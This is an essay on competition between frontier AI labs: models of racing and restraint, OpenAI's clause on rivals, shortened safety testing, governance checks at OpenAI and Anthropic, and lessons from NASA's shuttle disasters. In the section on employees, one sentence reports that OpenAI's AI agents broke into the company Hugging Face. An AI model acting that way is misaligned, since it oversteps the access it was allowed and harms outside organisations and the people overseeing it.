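*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. The paper also finds that when the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed.

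Restraint becomes possible if firms can see each other stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each leave the race permanently. A disaster would end both firms' profits, so once the risk is high enough, each prefers to stop provided the other does too. If each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped, the race ends at a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue alone. But if each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. The same happens if each thinks it too likely that the other will never stop.

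Information therefore helps in this model, whereas it does harm in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The difference is that a firm can now respond to what it learns. Even so, better monitoring can backfire up to a point. When trust is moderate, faster detection means a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first, so both may wait. Even faster detection solves this problem.

In a later paper, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is danger only when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. The outcome depends on how the danger compares with two cutoffs:

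- Below (1 − g)(a − b), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace.
- Between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, they may either race or keep to a safe pace.
- Above (1 − g)a, they can keep to a safe pace, and endless racing is no longer stable.

Here *a* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, *b* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed. Danger is the rate at which a disaster would occur during a race. If *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

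Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off if both moved at the safe pace, but neither can make that happen by slowing down alone. In one example, where the danger is 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a lifetime payoff of 0.3396, against 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to make a profit-maximising leader race.

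Fudenberg and Koh's results give some support to the hope that danger will make labs cooperate. But in both papers the firms know how dangerous their technology is, and Anthropic's trouble with ambiguous tests suggests that real labs often don't. Two labs that read the same evidence differently may disagree about whether they have reached the point where slowing down benefits them. Internal deployment also makes it more tempting to break a shared pace, because a firm that uses new models privately before releasing them can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

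### How much one lab can achieve alone

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate the value of restraint by a single lab. In the paper's scenario, three labs pass through a "takeoff" period, which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a common rule sets the pace that is best for all three together, the period lasts 69 months and the chance is about 4%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, the others slow down partway, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

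Devoting more computing power to safety doesn't make up for the speed of the race. In Gan's scenario, the racing labs devote 5% of their computing power to safety. Forcing all of them to devote 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe only to about 54%.

Gan also asks why the labs go so fast. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period, by 0.083. Waiting a month reduces the value of a lab's future by 0.25%. Because each lab counts only its own third of the danger, impatience alone would make it refuse any month of delay that reduced the hazard by less than three times 0.25%, or 0.0075. The labs refuse to wait even though another month would reduce the hazard by 11 times that much, so the commercial prize for arriving first must explain the rest.

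That reasoning is sound, but it assumes the speed it is meant to explain. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then works out how attractive the prize must be to make them do so. The 75% figure comes from a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and Gan calls the numbers illustrative. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the prize accounts for an average of 44% of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 65% in the main case. The finding about a lone lab is easier to accept, because Fudenberg and Koh find a similar weakness in one-sided restraint using a quite different model.

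There is also a little evidence about how people behave from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps that raised their own risk of a setback. They were more likely to choose the unsafe move if they had fallen behind or if their opponent had just made one. The risk fell only on the player who took it, unlike a catastrophe that everyone shares, and volunteers have much less at stake than a company. But a lab considering slowing down alone would fear this habit of answering one unsafe move with another.

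### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets the company lower its safeguards in response to a rival's weaker ones, as long as it announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully increase. This applies to models that a rival has developed but not released, as well as to released ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts, which would be hard for a model still inside another company.

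OpenAI says the requirement to stay more protective is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, and it would help. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader cuts its own safety because a less careful follower could otherwise overtake it. Two labs that both followed OpenAI's rule would not pose this threat to each other, because neither could be less protective than the other. But a third lab without such a rule could lead both to weaken their safeguards almost to its own level.

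The condition about overall risk is less reassuring. Once one dangerous model is widely available, a second or third may add little to the danger. Each lab could honestly conclude that its own change was harmless, even if the changes together did a lot of damage.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", the danger that other companies' models already pose. Because this is part of the ordinary review, OpenAI does not have to announce an adjustment or show that it is still more careful than the rival. A careless competitor could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards, and outsiders might learn of this only if OpenAI chose to mention it when explaining the release.

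### Has competition shortened testing?

The best-known evidence is an April 2025 Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and reported that the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. One person then testing models for the company called this "reckless".

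OpenAI confirmed part of the report in the framework it published four days later, writing that it could release better models "more often than ever" and needed automated tests that could keep up. The framework did not give testing times or mention pressure from competitors. OpenAI attributed the faster pace to advances in reasoning that had made it possible to add new abilities with less training. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of preparedness, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson referred it to the new framework.

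Heidecke may be right that less time does not always mean worse testing. A computer can run in an afternoon what once took a team several weeks, and a small update needs less scrutiny than a model as new as GPT-4 was. But a laboratory study with human volunteers takes months however good the software is, and experts need time to find weaknesses that nobody thought to write a test for. OpenAI's framework requires automated tests for every model it covers but leaves these slower methods to the advisory group's discretion, so they are the easiest to leave out when releases come close together.

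The documents show that OpenAI was releasing models faster and relying more on automated tests. The claims that the testing got worse and that competition was to blame rest on eight people whose names and positions are not public. Eight sources are a lot for a story of this kind, though, and OpenAI did not dispute the shorter testing times in its replies. The report is from early 2025, and testing was not permanently limited to a few days. In August 2026, OpenAI spent more than three weeks on further tests of Astra before deciding that it had reached the Critical threshold.

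Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. The experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest rating. They put the chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe within five years at 16.6%, with catastrophe meaning something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Assuming practical countermeasures were in place, they put the chance at no more than 10%, so they apparently think the risk can be reduced. These estimates are opinions and can't show that competition has shortened any particular test.

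### The race to the top

Dario Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also improve safety. He says Anthropic tries to start a "Race to the Top" by adopting a responsible practice and becoming known for it. Some people join Anthropic because of the practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

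Amodei in effect rejects the assumption that safety and speed trade off one for one. If a safety practice attracts better researchers, a lab may become more careful and more capable at once. Safety could also attract customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models competing businesses that all use one company's AI, such as travel agencies with a customer service chatbot. An agency loses money if its chatbot gives bad legal advice, and a safer chatbot gives it an advantage over other agencies. In the model, competition generally makes these businesses spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits.

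However, Tsoy's result doesn't carry over easily to the labs. The AI supplier may spend too little on safety because its customers get part of the benefit of that spending. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks. A travel agency can notice that a chatbot gives bad advice and switch suppliers, but it has no similar way to discover that a model would help someone build a weapon, and most of the victims would not be the agency's customers.

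Amodei accepts that competition also drives a race to the bottom. He admits that his own strategy has a problem, because Anthropic has more influence over other labs when it is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote, he adds that a company that isn't leading can still start a race to the top, though with less force.

Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, cites both admissions in arguing against him. In his view, if Anthropic builds more powerful models to set an example, rivals will copy the models too. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate, so he considers this a bad trade, especially if a lab slightly behind the leader could set much the same example. He likes the idea of using recruits but suspects that some name a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters.

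Outsiders can't easily judge the hiring story because Amodei doesn't name the practices or companies that changed. His argument that a leader has more influence is plausible, but it would justify almost any increase in speed unless Anthropic said how much acceleration was too much. The best test is what other labs have adopted.

### What has spread between labs

OpenAI has adopted some good practices from its competitors. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, it says that its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy, and that a framework from Meta partly informed its criteria for deciding which dangers to track. These footnotes are good evidence of imitation, but they don't show that recruits or customers caused it. Governments were also pressing companies to publish safety frameworks, and sixteen companies had promised in Seoul to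 do so.

The idea of embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access like an employee's, spread even faster. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and OpenAI soon followed. But Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given evaluators the full access their promises implied, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. Competition may have helped the idea spread, but it also gives each lab a reason to limit what evaluators can see.

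Weaker rules can spread in the same way. The revised Anthropic policy that OpenAI credited in its footnote already contained the wider escape clause, which Anthropic had adopted six months before OpenAI adopted its own. There is no public proof that OpenAI copied the clause, and OpenAI's version has its own limit, since it requires OpenAI to remain more protective than the rival. But OpenAI's staff had read a policy in which the lab best known for caution gave itself more room to lower its standards.

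Promises to stop also spread, at least on paper. The companies in Seoul agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own limits. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, OpenAI's framework still required it to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. This does not fit a simple race to the bottom, in which Anthropic's closest competitor would immediately drop its similar rule too.

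But a lab that copies a promise to stop gives up almost nothing until a model triggers it. Reports and outside evaluators require more, since they take staff time and reduce secrecy, but a lab can probably make up for that through its reputation with recruits. A long delay can cost a lab hundreds of millions of dollars and lose it a place among the leaders, and Amodei gives no example of recruits or customers persuading a rival to accept one. A lab that slows down alone has to hope that its rivals will follow. Labs could lose less by slowing down together, though they would have to do so without breaking antitrust law.

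## Who inside a lab can say no

Competition gives a lab's managers reasons to hurry, so it matters whether anyone else can stop them. A board can dismiss the chief executive, owners can replace the board, customers can switch to another company, and employees can refuse to do the work. To block a dangerous release, however, the people with these powers must also learn of the danger in time and be willing to accept the consequences of acting.

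### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

Few boards have been as free to put safety ahead of profit as OpenAI's was in 2023. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose directors chose their own successors. In 2019 it moved its business into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest, but the nonprofit's directors kept full control. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes how OpenAI capped investors' profits and advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". The directors' only duty was apparently to the mission of building safe AGI that benefits everyone, and they seem to have owned little or no equity in the business.

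The OpenAI directors' legal position was much stronger than their access to information. They reportedly learned of ChatGPT's release only after it had happened. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. According to press accounts that Fried and Reiter cite, the four worried that Altman was selling products too hastily and telling them too little, though personal tensions may also have played a part.

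Microsoft, which had committed up to $13 billion and received only a few minutes' notice, pressed for Altman's return, as did other investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One of them replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and his colleagues, and on 20 November about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow him there unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed their letter, and so did Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive three days earlier. On 22 November the directors gave in, and only D'Angelo of the four kept his seat.

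TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* notes that the employees held valuable equity in a company worth more than $80 billion. This gave them an obvious financial reason to want Altman back, but they probably had other reasons too. The directors had explained very little, and Microsoft's offer meant that employees could leave and still have jobs with the same colleagues. The letter doesn't show how much each reason mattered.

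Fried and Reiter call the outcome "double trouble", because the directors put the investors at risk and also set back their own cause. Altman stayed, while most of the directors and some of the more safety-minded researchers left. The paper's other example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, Unilever agreed to let a group of self-appointed directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel, and Unilever responded by giving that company a permanent right to sell it there. Fried and Reiter conclude that directors who answer to nobody may do too much as well as too little.

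That warning is fair, but it rests on two companies, and Fried and Reiter accept that OpenAI's directors may have had motives other than safety. Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever had settled their disagreements in private for about two decades before the fight over Israel. Dismissing a popular chief executive is one of the most disruptive things a board can do. Employees would have had much less reason to leave if OpenAI's directors had ordered a six-week delay to one model, so the crisis is poor evidence about whether a board could enforce such a delay.

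### What the 2025 restructuring preserved

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have kept a large stake but lost control. Fried and Reiter report that SoftBank had made new funding conditional on OpenAI removing its cap on profits. OpenAI removed the cap, but the nonprofit kept control because the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose approval OpenAI needed, insisted on it. Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has had the right to appoint and replace every director of the company.

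The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a more precise power than dismissing the chief executive. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes it as a veto over safety-related decisions. OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general lets the committee halt a model's release, which goes beyond the committee's powers under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

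Jesse Fried doubts that the new structure restrains anyone more than the old one did. He told Gioino that Altman selected the current board, and that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. Directors on both boards should at least hear about new models early, but they might then have to block, on the Foundation's behalf, a release they had been planning for as company directors. OpenAI presented its 2026 pauses as the company's own decisions, so we can't tell from them whether the committee would overrule management.

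Fried also thinks a stock-market listing could put the agreement under pressure. If investors won't pay a good price because of OpenAI's structure, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to change the terms. WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that Altman postponed the listing to 2027, citing safety concerns. The first attempt to end the nonprofit's control failed because two state officials had a legal right to object, and it is harder for investors or employees to weaken that right than to pressure a board into giving way.

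### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its own check on management in 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, and over time they would come to choose a majority of the directors. TIME reported in 2024 that the Trust was due to choose three of the five directors by that November. Anthropic expected the trustees to deal with rare, important questions rather than everyday business. One such question was whether the company's leaders had enough incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks when they also wanted to be first to market.

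The trustees cannot order Anthropic to delay a model. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they also cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. They can only remove the directors they have elected and appoint others who might do either. That would take time, so a model could be on sale before the new directors met.

The trustees also depend on Anthropic for much of what they know. At first they had a right to advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company. In April 2026, with version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised them regular briefings and let them request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. These may be the Trust's most useful new powers, because trustees can now check management's account of a danger with a reviewer management did not choose alone. But Anthropic still doesn't need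 the Trust's approval for every Risk Report.

Outside reviewers matter more because few trustees have been specialists in AI safety. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, was one of the first five, but he resigned before joining the US government's AI Safety Institute in April 2024. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, comes from global health. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) writes that the Trust still looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

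It has never been clear how easily Anthropic's shareholders could overrule the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. A "failsafe" lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without its consent. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who helped design the Trust, explains that the required majority grows as the company's technology becomes more powerful. Anthropic did not publish the size of these majorities, so *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that the company had not shown that trustees could do anything shareholders disliked. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gives a more reassuring but tentative reading of the company's charter before the listing, in which Anthropic could not take away the Trust's powers while the Trust kept its special stock.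 Both readings may be right if the failsafe is in a separate agreement.

Fried likes the failsafe because trustees who know that investors can remove them will avoid going too far. That should prevent another crisis like OpenAI's. But the failsafe also makes the Trust weakest when restraint would cost investors the most, since they would then have the strongest reason to remove trustees trying to force a long pause.

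### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares on 19 November. Its five classes of stock separate owning part of the company from controlling it.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
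| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on limited matters | No |
| N | Strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share, 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |

In his Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), Michael Hiltzik complains that public shareholders will have no voice in running the company and must trust the founders. The complaint is reasonable as a matter of investors' rights, but the arrangement has an advantage for safety because shareholders who dislike a delay can't vote out the directors who allowed it. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which makes it harder for shareholders to sue. But nobody can sue on the public's behalf if the directors neglect safety. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general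 counsel in 2024, told TIME that this legal form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate".

The new structure may also have changed who can overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to do so if the employees support them. Fried, in defending the failsafe, assumed that investors would use it to restrain the trustees. If Mowshowitz is right, the managers can now overrule the trustees who are supposed to supervise them. Once most of the founders have left, their special share disappears and the Trust becomes much more powerful.

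Because the Trust chooses most of the directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules on independent directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the board's nominations and governance committee. The members of the separate safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have experience of large organisations, but neither is an AI researcher, so they will need good technical advice to challenge the founders.

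The founders know the technology well and have an enormous financial interest in it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 245 million shares for each of them, including some stock options. Each holding was worth about $26 billion at $106.45, the closing price on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay in November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $5 billion. They could still afford a fall in the share price, but they may dislike one because it would also reduce what they can give to causes they care about.

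Anthropic has had to tell outsiders more in order to list its shares. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company's 335-page filing includes 93 pages of risks. In those pages, Anthropic concedes that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a finance professor who says that long lists of risks are common. Investors can learn from such a warning that a danger exists, but not how close it is or what the latest tests found.

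The prospectus is also inconsistent about what Anthropic would give up. It warns that the company's mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, yet Mowshowitz finds that the company tied slowing down to action across the industry and claimed it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI. Within weeks of the prospectus's publication, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model from November to January, or longer if safety work had not progressed enough. WPXI reports that the company had just raised $81 billion, and its shares rose on the news. Going public evidently did not prevent the delay, but Amodei announced it himself, so it is not evidence that directors or trustees could impose a delay he opposed.

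### When a customer wants fewer limits

Large customers can pressure a lab by threatening to leave. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that two business customers bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Such customers can see whether Anthropic's models are reliable, but they usually know little about its tests for dangerous abilities. They also want better models soon, so they have little reason to ask for a delay.

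Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense in early 2026 shows how much pressure a government customer can put on a lab. Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which draws on reporting by Politico, describes the refusal as covering some offensive operations. The department responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* adds that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, used two supply-chain laws against it.

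Unlike an ordinary customer, who can only stop buying, a government can also discourage others from buying and restrict where a company sells. In late June, after months of conflict between Anthropic and the administration, the Commerce Department lifted export restrictions it had placed on two of the company's models. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its public positions could still bring investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that affect its staff.

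Anthropic's refusal meets the test of restraint that requires a sacrifice, though it differs from a pause. Anthropic risked government business and its relations with the administration by forbidding certain uses, but it could keep training new models and selling them to everyone else. It could also survive without the Pentagon because it had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly from businesses. A pause would have held back the whole company while its rivals continued.

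The case also suggests that more outside power over a lab does not always lead to more caution. The government wanted fewer limits, and management refused. A lab that its government could easily overrule might be safer in some respects, but it would have found it harder to refuse these uses.

### What employees can do

Employees often know about a problem before the board does, and a lab can't replace its best researchers quickly. Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, and its revenue over the previous year was more than $6.6 million per employee. When almost everyone at OpenAI threatened to leave in 2023, the directors gave in within two days. An employee acting alone has far less power and may risk a career, a visa or a fortune in shares.

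OpenAI used to make speaking out even riskier. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, said the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. Insiders and the press changed the company's decision in this case, though OpenAI gave up little except some control over what people said.

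In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked labs to stop punishing criticism about risks and to let staff anonymously contact the board, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted protection for people who went public after other routes had failed, partly because whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct. That October, in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to let staff report breaches anonymously and not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people raising safety concerns. These commitments met some of the letter's requests, but nobody has shown that the letter prompted them.

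Anthropic expanded its reporting channels in February 2026 and added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might breach the policy. It also has rules against retaliation. These measures should help staff who notice a missed test or a misleading report. But the channels cover breaches of the policy, which no longer includes the promise to pause. An employee who thinks the company should stop training therefore can't report a failure to stop as a breach.

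Current and former employees have had more visible success in changing what their leaders say. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a British researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts drew responses from politicians in both parties. Four days later Amodei called on the industry to pace the frontier and promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Altman agreed.

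The timing suggests the letter and resignation had some influence. But OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the company Hugging Face that July, and reports of further incidents kept appearing. Coxon himself wrote that "warning shots" like this attack had made agreements among American labs more viable. The labs might have done much the same without him, though perhaps later.

Google employees won a more expensive concession in 2018, when thousands signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in February 2025. The employees won because many of them wanted the same thing and Google could easily do without the money.

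These cases suggest that formal control can fail when staff and investors favour growth, but does not always. It failed at OpenAI in 2023, when the directors tried to remove the chief executive against the wishes of nearly all the staff. In 2025, however, the attorneys general preserved the nonprofit's control against the wishes of management and a major investor. Employees have forced changes to contracts and military work, but there is no public case of employees or a board forcing a frontier lab to hold back a valuable model that its chief executive wanted to release.

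Resigning in protest also weakens the position of the people who stay. Sutskever and Murati left OpenAI in 2024, as did Jan Leike, who ran its long-term safety research and moved to Anthropic. They could speak more freely afterwards, but colleagues who shared their worries had fewer senior allies in the next argument about a release.

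## How safety standards slip inside an organisation

A board or an employee can object to a dangerous decision only if somebody recognises the danger, and often no single decision looks dangerous. Staff accept a small departure from a safety standard, nothing bad happens, and the next departure worries them less, until such departures seem normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this the normalisation of deviance. She developed the idea by studying how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, and all seven people on board died.

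### The shuttle's damaged seals

Rubber O-rings about a quarter of an inch thick sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. Each joint had a primary ring and a backup. The designers did not intend hot gas from the burning fuel to damage either one.

On the second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, blamed flaws in the putty that shielded the rings. The next boosters that NASA recovered showed no erosion, so the problem looked minor.

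In February 1984 the tenth flight returned with erosion in two joints. This time the engineers calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and in the laboratory a ring missing 0.095 inches still held under high pressure. They concluded that some erosion was acceptable. Their work was careful, but they had replaced a standard of no erosion with a standard of no more than 0.090 inches. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, rejected this kind of reasoning. He argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, the design has failed and engineers can't claim a safety factor of three, because the beam should not have cracked at all.

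Worse damage followed in 1985. In January, after exceptionally cold nights in Florida, a shuttle flew with its seals at about 53°F (12°C), and gas got past the primary rings in two joints. Thiokol told reviewers that the next flight might behave the same way and that this was acceptable. On an April flight, one primary ring never sealed. It lost 0.171 inches to erosion, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and gas began to erode the backup. NASA then imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until somebody had dealt with the problem. But the manager of the booster project waived the constraint for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

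The evening before that launch, forecasters expected temperatures below freezing. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which the seals had flown. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers conferred privately and overruled the engineers. The engineers were arguing against conclusions that their own company had defended in earlier reviews. They had also concentrated on the flights with damage, which showed no clear link to temperature because a warm flight had suffered damage too. The commission later included the undamaged flights and found that the seals had shown heat damage on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above and on all four of the colder ones.

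In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argues that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules, although many people believed they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. She finds the same sequence repeated for years. A sign of danger appeared, engineers formally acknowledged the risk, reviewed the evidence and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew. Its safe return then became evidence for the next review. The warnings look obvious when listed together, but staff met them months apart, often with undamaged flights in between. Vaughan also describes "structural secrecy", in which an organisation divides its work among so many teams that hardly anyone sees the whole pattern, even when nobody is hiding it.

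NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003, and another seven people died. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch. NASA's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam like this, but foam had come off on most of the flights with usable pictures. Engineers gradually came to treat the foam loss as a repair job between flights. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters, and NASA launched the next shuttle the following month without fixing the cause.

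While Columbia was in orbit in 2003, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that year that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual requirement was to prove that it was safe. The board also found that several practices from the Challenger years had returned despite NASA's reforms after 1986, including too little concern about unexpected behaviour, a safety programme that did not raise concerns, and pressure from the schedule.

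### Pressure towards the boundary

Vaughan explains how people come to accept departures from the rules. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen tried to explain why those departures tend to go in one direction. He pictured work as moving around inside three boundaries. If it crosses the first, the organisation runs out of money; if it crosses the second, staff have more to do than they can bear; and if it crosses the third, there may be an accident.

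Managers demand efficiency to keep work within budget, and staff find easier ways to do their jobs to keep their workload manageable. Both pressures tend to move work towards the limit of what is safe. People notice the budget and workload limits every week, when they overspend or work late, but they may not discover where the safety limit is until they cross it.

Backup protections can make that boundary even harder to see. When a system has several layers of defence, skipping one usually has no visible effect. Different teams may each skip a different layer, reasonably believing that the others will hold. Rasmussen therefore expected that campaigns urging people to be careful would need constant renewal. He preferred to make the boundary visible and teach people to recognise when they were close to it.

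Some organisations seem to resist this drift. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power, and called the safest examples high-reliability organisations. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe what such organisations have in common. Their staff treat a small failure as a possible sign of a large one and distrust simple explanations. They pay close attention to the people doing the work and practise recovering from errors. In an emergency, the person who knows most makes the decision, whatever their rank.

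In one example, a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. His commanders sent all airborne planes to bases on land until the crew had found the tool. The next day they praised him at a formal ceremony, even though he had probably caused the problem and the delay was expensive. Everyone on board learned that reporting a mistake was worth the trouble.

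These theories are persuasive partly because the researchers knew how each story ended. In experiments published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who are told the outcome of an event judge it to have been much more predictable than people who are not told. Vaughan carefully reconstructed what engineers knew at each stage, but she still chose a case that ended in disaster. By 2003 NASA had granted waivers for more than 3,000 shuttle components whose failure could destroy the vehicle. Almost none of those waivers led to an accident, so a waiver alone is weak evidence that an accident will follow.

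Research on high-reliability organisations has the reverse problem, because researchers described organisations with good records but made few comparisons with similar ones that failed. Some of the habits they described might be common in both. Luck may also account for part of a good record. Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), examined the American nuclear weapons forces, which had never had an accidental detonation, and found a long list of near misses that officials had often played down.

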